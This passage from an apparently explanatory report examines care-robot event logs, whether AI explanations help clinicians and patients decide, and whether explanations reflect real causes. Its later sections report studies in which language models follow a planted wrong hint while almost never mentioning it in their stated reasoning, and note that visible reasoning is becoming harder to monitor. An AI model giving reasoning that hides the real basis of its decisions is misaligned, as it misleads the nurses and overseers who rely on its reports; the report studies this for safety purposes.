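A recorder in a bedroom may capture the patient undressing or talking to visitors, or a roommate who never agreed to be recorded. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) noted that researchers still had to work out what a recorder should store, how often, over what period, and how to keep the data private. Some robots already on sale give patients reason to worry. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) examined three consumer robots, none of them for care, and found that all three appeared to collect and transmit more personal data than their main function required. One, a lawnmower, sent its location without encryption. An outside computer had stayed connected to its message server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes.

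Defenders of recording can reply that a recorder need not keep everything. If it kept 30 seconds of sound around each of ten events a day, it would store five minutes instead of 24 hours. It could also replace people with virtual figures, as GARMI's recorder does. But both measures lose evidence. The clip of the patient saying "I feel shaky" would be kept only if any speech counted as an event, and a virtual figure might not show that she looked confused. A reasonable compromise is to keep detailed records for a few days, and longer only if someone reports a problem, though harm that nobody notices in time would go uninvestigated.

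The manufacturer may also control the data. Investigators of crashes involving self-driving cars needed the makers' help to read proprietary data loggers. In many cases the companies shared the data voluntarily, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. An open format would let an independent investigator read a log without the maker's software, but the investigator would still have to obtain the log. The hospital therefore needs its own copy, or a legal right to demand one. It also needs a list of what the decision codes mean, because the draft standard lets the manufacturer or operator define them.

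Even a complete and accurate log may not contain the reason for a robot's decision. If the robot follows a fixed rule, the entry "timer ended, tablet in cup" is the reason. A learned predictor might record only "score 0.31, threshold 0.30", and a language model planner might record only a sentence of explanation that may not reflect how it reached the decision. Storing more of a neural network's inputs and outputs doesn't explain why it produced those outputs.

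Investigators often don't need to know how the software made its calculations. Rose's fictional investigators found the damaged sensors and the dependence on the hub without knowing this about the fall detector. When the calculation does matter, engineers can apply the test from why-because analysis by running the same software again with one of the stored inputs changed. If the predictor calls a nurse at 17:21 when they replace "sleepy" with "shaky", the mishearing explains the delay.

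The test requires the exact software version that was running that evening. The draft standard has only an optional field for the robot's version number, so the hospital would have to make sure the manufacturer recorded the software version and kept a copy of the software. Because a language model planner's choices can vary, engineers would also have to run the planner many times with each word, and they might only be able to conclude that the mishearing had made the delay more likely.

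## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Investigators can spend weeks on a robot's log, but a patient or nurse who receives an explanation usually has to act on it within minutes. Researchers testing whether explanations help at that point may measure trust, understanding, agreement or correct decisions, and an explanation that improves one of these may not improve the others. Suppose the robot in the refused-tablet case sends the nurse a convincing explanation for a mistaken alert. He may trust the robot more, feel that he understands it and agree that the patient needs him, but still go to the wrong bedside.

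Two robot experiments at Uppsala University in Sweden measured what people believed and whether they agreed with the robot. The experiments that measured whether people made correct decisions used medical software without a robot.

### Four o'clock or five o'clock

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, tested what people do when a home robot contradicts a user's memory. They recruited 187 people online and analysed the answers of the 176 who finished the study and passed its attention checks. Each participant saw one of four videos, filmed from the point of view of a fictional user. The user comes home from a mindfulness session and asks a Furhat robot to record it. The robot does so, then says it is 4 PM and time for the user's medicine, but the user remembers that it is due at 5 PM.

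The videos varied in transparency and sociability. When the user questions the time, the highly transparent robot explains where its information comes from, mentioning an iPad and the family's shared account, and says the latest schedule lists 4 PM. The less transparent robot just states the time. The sociable robot also greets the user, introduces itself, recalls earlier conversations, expresses empathy and gestures, while the less sociable one gives only the necessary information.

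Participants then put themselves in the user's place and chose when to take the medicine. Ten refused it or gave another answer. Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 113 (68 per cent) followed the robot.

| Robot | Chose 4 PM (robot) | Chose 5 PM (memory) | Share following the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High transparency, high sociability | 28 | 13 | 68% |
| High transparency, low sociability | 24 | 18 | 57% |
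| Low transparency, high sociability | 34 | 9 | 79% |
| Low transparency, low sociability | 27 | 13 | 68% |

Neither transparency nor sociability had a statistically significant effect on the choice, so chance could easily have produced the differences in the table. Transparency may still have an effect. Overall, 63 per cent followed the transparent robot and 73 per cent followed the other. By a standard calculation from the underlying counts, transparency could have lowered the share who followed the robot by as much as 25 percentage points or raised it by as much as 3.

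Transparency did change whom people blamed. After choosing a time, participants said what they thought had most likely caused the disagreement. The last column of the next table combines the answers for all four robots.

| Most likely reason | Low transparency | High transparency | Share who chose 4 PM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 50% | 22% | 87% |
| A fault or wrong information in the robot | 20% | 19% | 46% |
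| Someone else changed the settings | 5% | 35% | 34% |
| The clocks or time zone changed | 13% | 6% | 63% |

People who blamed the user's memory nearly always followed the robot, while most of those who suspected another person did not. If each belief affected people's choices in the same way whichever robot they saw, the shift in blame alone would have lowered the share following the robot by about 15 percentage points. Among all 176 participants, the share fell by 10 points, from 69 to 59 per cent. The experiment may have been too small to confirm an effect of this size. However, participants gave a reason only after choosing a time, so some who chose 4 PM may have blamed the user's memory to justify their choice.

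Wang and colleagues call the overall result overtrust, and point out that 16 of the 35 people who suspected the robot still took the medicine when it told them to. But the story has no correct answer, because a doctor might have moved the dose to 4 PM, or a child might have changed the schedule while playing with the iPad. So nobody can tell whether the explanation improved people's decisions or only changed them.

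The experiment has other limits. Participants watched a video of one type of robot and had no medicine to take. They also learned of the 5 PM time from the video, so they were not relying on their own memory of it. A person at home might sensibly check the label or phone a pharmacist, but the only questionnaire option that covered these actions was "other".

The change in blame still matters, because a patient who wrongly concludes that her memory is failing may stop objecting to the robot's other mistakes. Learning that somebody edited her schedule lets her ask who did it. Participants did not trust the transparent robot more than the other one on any of five scales, so measuring only trust would have missed this effect.

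### A robot that persuaded more than it informed

An earlier experiment found that an explanation can persuade people who have taken in little of it. In *A case study in designing trustworthy interactions* (Zhong, Fraile and colleagues, 2023), 147 mothers watched a video in which Pepper, a humanoid robot with a built-in screen, checks a pregnant woman called Mary for depression. Pepper uses data from her phone, her answers to a standard questionnaire and her tone of voice. It recommends that she see a doctor, but she declines.

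In the more transparent version, Pepper tells Mary that she scored 13 out of 30 and that it usually recommends a doctor for scores of 10 or more. It also mentions her tone of voice, and its screen shows how much each of her survey answers in the app contributed to its first assessment. In the less transparent version, Pepper says less about its data and shows a drawing of the stages of pregnancy.

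Participants who saw the transparent version agreed more with Pepper and less with Mary's refusal, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Zhong and colleagues also varied how human Pepper sounded, which gave them four groups, and no two groups differed significantly after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The effect became clear only in an exploratory analysis that pooled the groups by transparency.

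To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants to describe what the robot had used for its prediction. Pepper mentioned tone of voice in the transparent version, but only 28 of the 75 people who heard that version included it in their answers, compared with 2 of 72 after the other version. Those who heard the transparent version were also no more likely to mention the questionnaire (64 per cent, compared with 71 per cent after the other version). Some may have known more than they wrote down, but participants tended to say that the transparent robot's decision was clear, which suggests that they overestimated how much they understood.

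Zhong and colleagues treat agreement as a sign that the robot is effective, because its purpose is to get at-risk women to accept an appointment. This is reasonable for Mary, whose score was above the cut-off. But no participant saw Pepper make a bad recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether the same style of explanation would persuade a woman who didn't need a doctor. Agreement is an even worse measure for a patient who refuses a tablet, because she should be free to keep refusing.

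### How a persuasive explanation leads to overreliance

Overreliance means following a machine's advice when one's own knowledge or other evidence should have outweighed it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. A nurse would be overrelying on a care robot if he found a tablet on the floor and still believed the robot's report that the patient had swallowed it.

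Deferring to a machine can be appropriate. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the term "cognitive deference" for giving an AI recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. According to the paper, whether this is appropriate depends on how good the recommendation is and on the grounds for accepting it. For example, a newly qualified nurse may be right to defer to a well-tested robot about a medicine he has never handled.

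Explanations would reduce overreliance if people found them less convincing when the advice was wrong. If explanations of right and wrong advice are equally convincing, they lead people to accept more of both kinds of advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened to people without medical training in a large experiment with skin photographs, run by researchers at MIT, Stanford, Columbia and elsewhere. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

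In the first part, 623 members of the public each decided whether 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged each photograph both with and without help from an AI model, which was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with the model's help.

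| Help given | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Of the four kinds of help, the written explanation was the most useful when the model was right and the most harmful when the model was wrong. It had the best overall results because the model was right five times out of six, but the overall differences between the four were small enough to be due to chance.

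Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Assuming that people would react in the same way to a less accurate model, the explanation improves accuracy on average only if the model is right more than 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5), or about 58 per cent, of the time. Above that level, a persuasive explanation can improve decisions on average while making overreliance worse, which harms the people whom the model gets wrong.

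Xu and colleagues suggest that written explanations are persuasive because they leave the reader little to work out. Readers have to interpret a heat map, whereas a paragraph gives them a complete story in confident prose. Written explanations can also change what people see. When the model wrongly called a harmless mole melanoma, one explanation it gave was that one half did not match the other. A reader who then looks for a mismatch will probably find one. GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were only partly present. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

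The instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more hesitant explanations might have misled fewer people. The study also used an older language model, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But newer models could still mislead people if their better writing makes the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

Many patients who live with a care robot are in a similar position to these participants. Suppose a patient can't remember whether she has taken her tablet, and the robot tells her, "Your cup is empty and I saw you drink, so you've had it." Both observations could be true with the tablet still in her pocket. If the robot had said only that she'd taken it, she might have checked with a nurse.

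### What clinicians do with explanations

Clinicians can check an explanation against their own knowledge, so they might be harder to mislead. In the early 2020s, US regulators asked developers to make the logic of medical AI open to review, partly hoping that clinicians would catch its errors. Two experiments from 2023 tested versions of this idea. Their explanations were simpler than those a language model can write today, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest.

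In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe two treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors saw the cases on a computer, some with no advice, some with what other doctors had prescribed, and others with an AI recommendation, either alone or with a list of the factors that had influenced it most.

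AI advice moved doctors' prescriptions for intravenous fluid by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what they chose without advice. Advice with an explanation moved them by 85, so the explanation added nothing measurable. Some doctors commented that the factors listed in the explanation made little physiological sense. The experiment measured how much the advice influenced prescriptions but not whether it improved them, since nobody knows the best dose for the patients involved.

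In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured how often clinicians made correct diagnoses. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map showed which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

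The researchers had also deliberately trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one. The difference was not significant, and heat maps could have recovered up to 7 points of accuracy or lowered it by a further 3. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To take this as a warning, a clinician would have had to realise that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia and that the model was using it to guess the patient's age.

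A more realistic experiment had a more encouraging result, but the explanations may not be the reason. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. A screen showed recommended doses, some of them dangerously high or low, along with four kinds of explanation. The doctors said they would stop the machine from automatically giving 83 per cent of the unsafe doses, or 92 per cent including cases where they asked for a second opinion. They also said they would stop 29 per cent of the safe ones.

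The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. This suggests that they recognised the danger from the dose itself. However, the unsafe doses were extreme, and a care robot's mistakes may be less obvious. For example, a nurse could not tell from the message "patient resting, no call needed" alone whether it was true.

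In the second part of the skin study, 153 primary care doctors had to name the disease in a photograph. This was much harder, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. The model's help raised this by about 21 percentage points. The doctors gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written explanation, though chance could account for the difference. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, because a doctor can use an explanation to check a diagnosis she already has in mind, while a member of the public uses it to form one.

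Another possible reason is that the doctors, who were right only about one time in nine, had few correct answers to lose, while the members of the public began at 70 per cent and had many more to lose. The researchers partly addressed this by giving the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the model more than the doctors did. In other studies, however, doctors resisted bad advice less well. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem, and Ankolekar cites one in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience.

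Some specialists benefit from explanations. In the eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 per cent with an AI prediction alone and 82.7 per cent when the system also explained it. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and then to 88.5 per cent with explanations, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight studies, or 16 per cent of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

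In these experiments, the prediction often improved accuracy more than the explanation did. Less experienced clinicians may benefit more from explanations, according to research by Gaube and colleagues cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025). This is compatible with the skin study, because people who know little can learn the most from a correct explanation but are also the least likely to notice a wrong one.

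### Why agreement is a poor measure

Agreeing with a robot is not always the correct decision. In a hypothetical example, a robot sends a nurse 100 alerts, 80 justified and 20 mistaken. The nurse decides correctly when he follows a justified alert or rejects a mistaken one.

| Explanation with each alert | Justified alerts followed | Mistaken alerts followed | Agreement with robot | Correct decisions |
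|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 8 | 68 | 72 |
| Persuasive | 76 | 18 | 94 | 78 |
| Easy to check | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

A researcher who measured agreement would recommend the persuasive explanation, although the one that is easy to check leads to ten more correct decisions. A researcher who tested only justified alerts would also recommend it, because the nurse follows 76 of them with the persuasive explanation and 72 with the other. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this limitation because participants received only correct advice, so everyone who agreed with it was also right. The study's researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have affected performance differently.

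Trust is also a poor measure of whether explanations improve decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, describes how 116 clinicians diagnosed the same set of lesions three times, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with explanations. Since the explanations always came last, some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same lesions again.

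In the skin study, written explanations made primary care doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without AI, their confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right, with a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match. With written explanations, the correlation rose to 0.49. This may matter even though the explanations did little for their accuracy, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague. Among members of the public, written explanations of wrong predictions made confidence a worse guide.

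Asking clinicians whether explanations help them doesn't settle the question either. Nagendran and colleagues found no relation between how useful doctors rated the explanations and how closely they followed the advice being explained. Other clinicians have said they were sceptical of AI advice and then relied on it. The intensive-care nurses in Istanbul said they would act on a machine's recommendation only if they could check it, but a hospital would have to watch them at work to find out whether this is true.

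### Designs that may help

An explanation seems most likely to reduce overreliance when it makes a mistake easy to find. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The studies were not about care robots, but the finding is easy to apply to them. A nurse can check an explanation such as "tablet still in cup" in seconds. But if the robot lists a refusal and a raised pulse as the main contributors to its score, he can confirm only that they occurred, not that they justified the alert.

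Another approach is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which covers designs that interrupt automatic acceptance of the machine's advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in single decisions, such designs have reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations have. But three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and they did particularly little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

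In the skin study, half the participants judged each photograph before seeing the model's advice, and the other half saw the advice first and later reconsidered without it. The two groups' final accuracy was about the same. The order seemed to affect deference, which the researchers measured by counting participants who were never right when the model was wrong. Showing the advice first raised their share by about 8 percentage points among the public, which was not significant, and by 19 points among doctors who received written explanations. This measure is rough because each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions. Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

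A nurse usually can't form his own judgment before hearing from the robot, because he comes to the patient in response to its alert. The robot could still give its observations before its conclusion. If the alert reads "refused tablet at 16:00, tablet still in cup, says she feels shaky", the nurse can decide how urgent the situation is before seeing the robot's priority rating. For a call about an unresponsive patient, this extra step would waste time.

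Showing uncertainty may also help, depending on how the machine presents it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the AI reported its confidence, and other research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when explanations showed where and why it might fail. But people can misread these displays. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), expert users saw a graph with a band around each prediction. The width of the band showed the uncertainty, but many users looked at its highest or lowest point instead. The bands also made them less confident in their decisions, which might be an improvement if they had been too sure before, but not if they had misread the graph. A short sentence such as "the television was on, so I may have misheard" would probably help a nurse on a ward more than a graph.

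The right amount of detail may depend on the reader's job. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) presents screens designed for software that recommends settings for a ventilator, a machine that helps patients breathe. The first screen shows the recommendation, how certain the system is and a warning if any input looks abnormal. A second screen shows which data were available, how much each factor mattered and a simple rule that approximates the calculation.

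Four doctors and four intensive-care nurses tried a mock-up. Both groups liked the first screen. The doctors also found the second useful, but the nurses thought it was too detailed. With only eight people, the difference may have little to do with their professions, particularly as the doctors had helped with earlier stages of the design and the nurses had not. The study measured opinions and whether people could understand the screens, so it can't show whether anyone would choose better ventilator settings.

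The nurses did want more detail in one case, when an abnormal value triggered a warning. They wanted to see the exact value and be able to correct it by hand. A care robot could offer the same option. A nurse who found the tablet in the patient's pocket could then change "taken" to "not taken", so the robot wouldn't base its next decision on the mistake.

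## Does a robot's explanation give the real cause?

A nurse can correct a wrong fact in a robot's record, but an explanation can give the wrong cause even if every fact in it is right. Suppose that in a variation on the refused-tablet case, the robot tells the nurse, "I called you because she missed her four o'clock tablet." The tablet is still in the cup, so the nurse believes the robot. In fact, the robot called because a faulty motion sensor had indicated that the patient was climbing out of bed, and it would have called even if she had taken the tablet.

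This does no harm that evening, because the patient needed her tablet anyway. But nobody repairs the sensor, which may keep sending nurses to sleeping patients or miss someone who gets up and falls. Checking the cup confirms that the patient missed a dose, but not that the missed dose caused the call.

An explanation can give the wrong cause whenever one process makes the decision and another writes the explanation. A language model given a list of the evening's events will tend to produce a reason that sounds likely. Missed doses are a common reason to call a nurse and broken sensors are a rare one, so when a broken sensor caused the call, a missed dose may well sound like the more plausible explanation.

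### Dividing a score among the readings

Feature attribution gives each of a predictor's inputs, or features, a share of the credit for its output. One common method, LIME, fits a simple model to the predictor's behaviour in similar cases, so Rudin's objection to imitations applies. Another, SHAP, uses Shapley values, originally a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

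Suppose an invented predictor uses three readings and calls a nurse when its score reaches 0.30. The table shows its score for every combination.

| Readings present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Missed dose | 0.11 |
| Motion alarm | 0.33 |
| Raised pulse | 0.09 |
| Missed dose and motion alarm | 0.51 |
| Missed dose and raised pulse | 0.15 |
| Motion alarm and raised pulse | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.55 |

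All three readings were present at 18:00, so the score was 0.55, which is 0.50 more than on a quiet evening. To divide this 0.50 among the readings, the method starts with none, adds them one at a time and measures how much each raises the score. That amount can depend on the order, so the method averages it over all six possible orders.

| Order of adding | Missed dose | Motion alarm | Raised pulse |
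|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, motion, pulse | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Dose, pulse, motion | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Motion, dose, pulse | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Motion, pulse, dose | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Pulse, dose, motion | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Pulse, motion, dose | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.12** | **0.34** | **0.04** |

The missed dose adds more when it is included after the motion alarm than before it, because this predictor rates the two together as worse than the sum of their separate effects. The three averages add up to exactly 0.50. Ten readings could be included in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the averages.

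The method works fairly well in this example. It ranks the motion alarm first, so a nurse who finds the patient asleep might suspect the sensor. But it can't show that the sensor is broken, because a real alarm and a false one would both get 0.34. It also gives the missed dose a share of 0.12, although the robot would have called without it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) adds that such methods show which features mattered most but not what associations the model has learned.

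The result also depends on what counts as a normal reading. Suppose the developers recorded their "normal" evenings in a laboratory where volunteers were always walking about, so the motion alarm was always on. The comparison would then start from 0.33 instead of 0.05, and the shares would be 0 for the motion alarm, 0.04 for the raised pulse and 0.18 for the missed dose. The arithmetic would be correct, and the robot would tell the nurse that the missed dose mattered most.

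### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. In the example, the score without the motion alarm would have been 0.15, so the robot would not have called. Without the missed dose, the score would have been 0.37, and the robot would still have called. These two results refute what the robot told the nurse.

In the basic test of an explanation's faithfulness, engineers change the supposed cause, hold everything else fixed and see whether the decision changes. Investigators can also run this test on an event recorder's stored readings.

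The test can fail when a decision has a backup cause. Suppose the patient had also pressed her call button, which always brings a nurse. Removing either the motion alarm or the button press alone would change nothing, so a careless engineer might conclude that neither had caused the call. The engineer has to remove both together to see that they matter.

Counterfactuals can also be true but unhelpful. The robot would not have called if the hospital had set the threshold at 0.60, but knowing this would not help anyone find the broken sensor. Changing a stored reading also tests only the software. If the patient really had been climbing out of bed, the effort might have raised her pulse too, so the same evening without the movement might have differed in more than one reading.

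### When a language model states its reasons

A language model planner can write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it chooses an action. This seems more promising than a reason written afterwards, because the text can influence the choice.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought is not enough by itself to explain a model's answer. The paper counts it as a faithful explanation only if the reasoning is sound, the answer depends on the steps, and the steps include every critical cause. It gives the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers traced the model's internal calculations and found that it partly used a kind of memorised table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying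 the one.

Developers often overlook the risk that a model's explanation does not give the real cause of its decision. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers that involved chains of thought. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 relied on the chain of thought to show how the model had reached its answers. The UK AI Security Institute's research, summarised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so some future planners may not provide a chain of thought.

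### Tests with medical exam questions

Afolabi and colleagues tested, without a robot, whether language models' stated reasoning gives the real cause of their medical answers. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model gave an answer and up to five steps of reasoning, and supported each step with a phrase from the question. The researchers then blanked out one of these phrases at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10 per cent of the removals changed the answer.

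If a model gives the same answer after one step of its reasoning is removed, this is weaker evidence that the step didn't matter than it seems. A doctor might diagnose pneumonia from a patient's fever, cough and chest X-ray, and would keep the diagnosis after losing one of these clues because the other two still support it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the reasoning matters.

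The other main test is more convincing because the researchers supplied the cause themselves, by adding to each question a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy without the hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
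| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

So the hint decided the answer in most cases, and two of the three models hardly ever mentioned it in their reasoning. Mentioning the hint did not stop Claude from following it. A planner that reads a patient's notes could come across a similar hint, such as a tired nurse's remark that the patient "always complains". If the planner then chose to wait and wrote that the patient seemed comfortable, nobody would know that the remark had influenced it.

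The researchers searched for mentions of the hint with a program that could miss subtle ones. Newer models have since replaced all three models in the study, and models improve in some ways. In the same study, example questions whose right answer was always B had almost no effect on the models, although a similar trick had lowered older models' accuracy by up to 36 points.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 questions from the same collection and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question. In one case, about a newborn with several abnormalities, GPT-4o-mini cited the baby's facial features and her heart defect. Its answer stayed the same without the facial features but changed without the heart defect. Across all the questions, removing a cited concept changed the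 answer 23.3 per cent of the time.

The figure was 21 per cent for correct answers and 40 per cent for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons later. But easy questions may contain more clues than needed, in which case removing one would rarely matter.

Answers can also change by chance. Rewording a question without changing its medical content altered the answer between 10 and 51 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Some concepts may therefore have seemed to matter only because the answer would have changed anyway. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) similarly warns that a changed answer doesn't by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

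Engineers who test a care robot's planner need to know how often its decision changes when nothing important has changed. Suppose they run it 50 times on one evening's record, which includes a missed dose and a motion alarm, and it calls the nurse 46 times. After they reword the record, it calls 45 times. If they instead remove the missed dose, it also calls 45 times, but if they remove the motion alarm, it calls only 6 times. Removing the missed dose made no more difference than rewording the record, so the engineers can reject the missed dose as the main cause.

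Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested models' reasoning as well as their answers by changing clinical facts in exam questions. When they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic", one model still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug. In 72.9 per cent of such edits, the reasoning did not mention the new fact and the answer stayed the same. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 per cent of them. Leaving out a changed age or sex might also be reasonable if it had no bearing on the question, but reasoning about the wrong form of an illness can't accurately describe how the model used the facts it was given. Most of the models whose reasoning the researchers could read were small and are now old.

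Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, defend chains of thought against tests that use hints. They argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false, because no short text can describe everything in a huge calculation. They tested three small models on science and general-knowledge questions. In some settings, replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of the cases that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, and in one setting it did so in 60 per cent, so the text had contributed to those answers. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts in nearly 90 per cent of cases. More attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting.

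This is a good reason not to dismiss every chain of thought that leaves something out. But it helps the nurse less, because an explanation that omits the broken sensor misleads him whether it counts as false or incomplete.

### Explanations built from the robot's own record

Developers can avoid some of these problems by building the explanation from a record the robot makes while it works. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, designed for two robots, one of which patrols the rehabilitation unit of a healthcare facility. This robot sends an alert to the staff's phones if it finds a hazard, such as a patient on the floor, or if it malfunctions. Staff can then ask it questions.

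One of the sample questions is why the robot didn't raise the alarm in room 102. In the version of the system that worked best, software assembles the answer in several steps:

1. It selects the relevant causes and circumstances from the robot's recent high-level logs.
2. A language model receives the question, a description of the robot and the selected information, and writes a full explanation.
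3. The software compares this explanation with a list of things the robot has already explained to the same person, and estimates how likely the person is to remember them.
4. If it finds a match, a second call to a language model shortens the explanation. Otherwise the person receives the full version.

The estimate in the third step is *e*^(−*λt*), where *t* is the time since the person last heard the information and *λ* sets how fast people forget. If *λ* were 0.02 a day, the nurse would have an 87 per cent chance of remembering after a week and a 55 per cent chance after 30 days.

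The evaluation used simulated conversations, not hospital staff, and mainly measured whether the system shortened the right explanations. With the best settings, the system cut explanations of familiar topics by 39 per cent after a week and 26 per cent after a month, and those of new topics by less than 5 per cent. Gebellí and colleagues also read a tenth of the explanations and judged them truthful. They had expected this because they had given the language model selected information that included the cause. This suggests a language model can retell a correct summary without distorting it, but the experiment didn't test whether the software could find the cause in a messy log.

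Suppose a patient in room 102 is on the floor behind her bed, and the robot's detector mistakes a heap of blankets on the bed for her. The log reads "person detected, lying in bed, no alarm", and the robot tells the nurse that it raised no alarm because it detected a person lying in bed. This explanation is faithful to the log, since the detection did lead to the decision. But detectors of this kind usually learn from example pictures, and the log contains only the detector's conclusion, so the robot can't explain why the detector mistook the blankets for a person.

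The record would be more useful in the case of the motion sensor. An entry such as "motion alarm, call nurse" would show that the missed dose did not trigger the call, although somebody would still have to inspect the sensor to learn that it was faulty. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reaches a similar judgement about a coffee-serving robot that logs what it does and why. Explanations from that log are reliable because they come directly from the program that plans the robot's actions, but developers have to extract them by hand.

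A language model that does the extracting can introduce new errors. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) tested this on a home-assistance robot by creating 20 situations with known causes, such as a blocked path or a charger left plugged in. They compared three ways of answering questions about what had happened, with 180 explanations for each.

| Method | Gave the true cause | Contained a false statement |
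|---|---|---|
| One language model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% |
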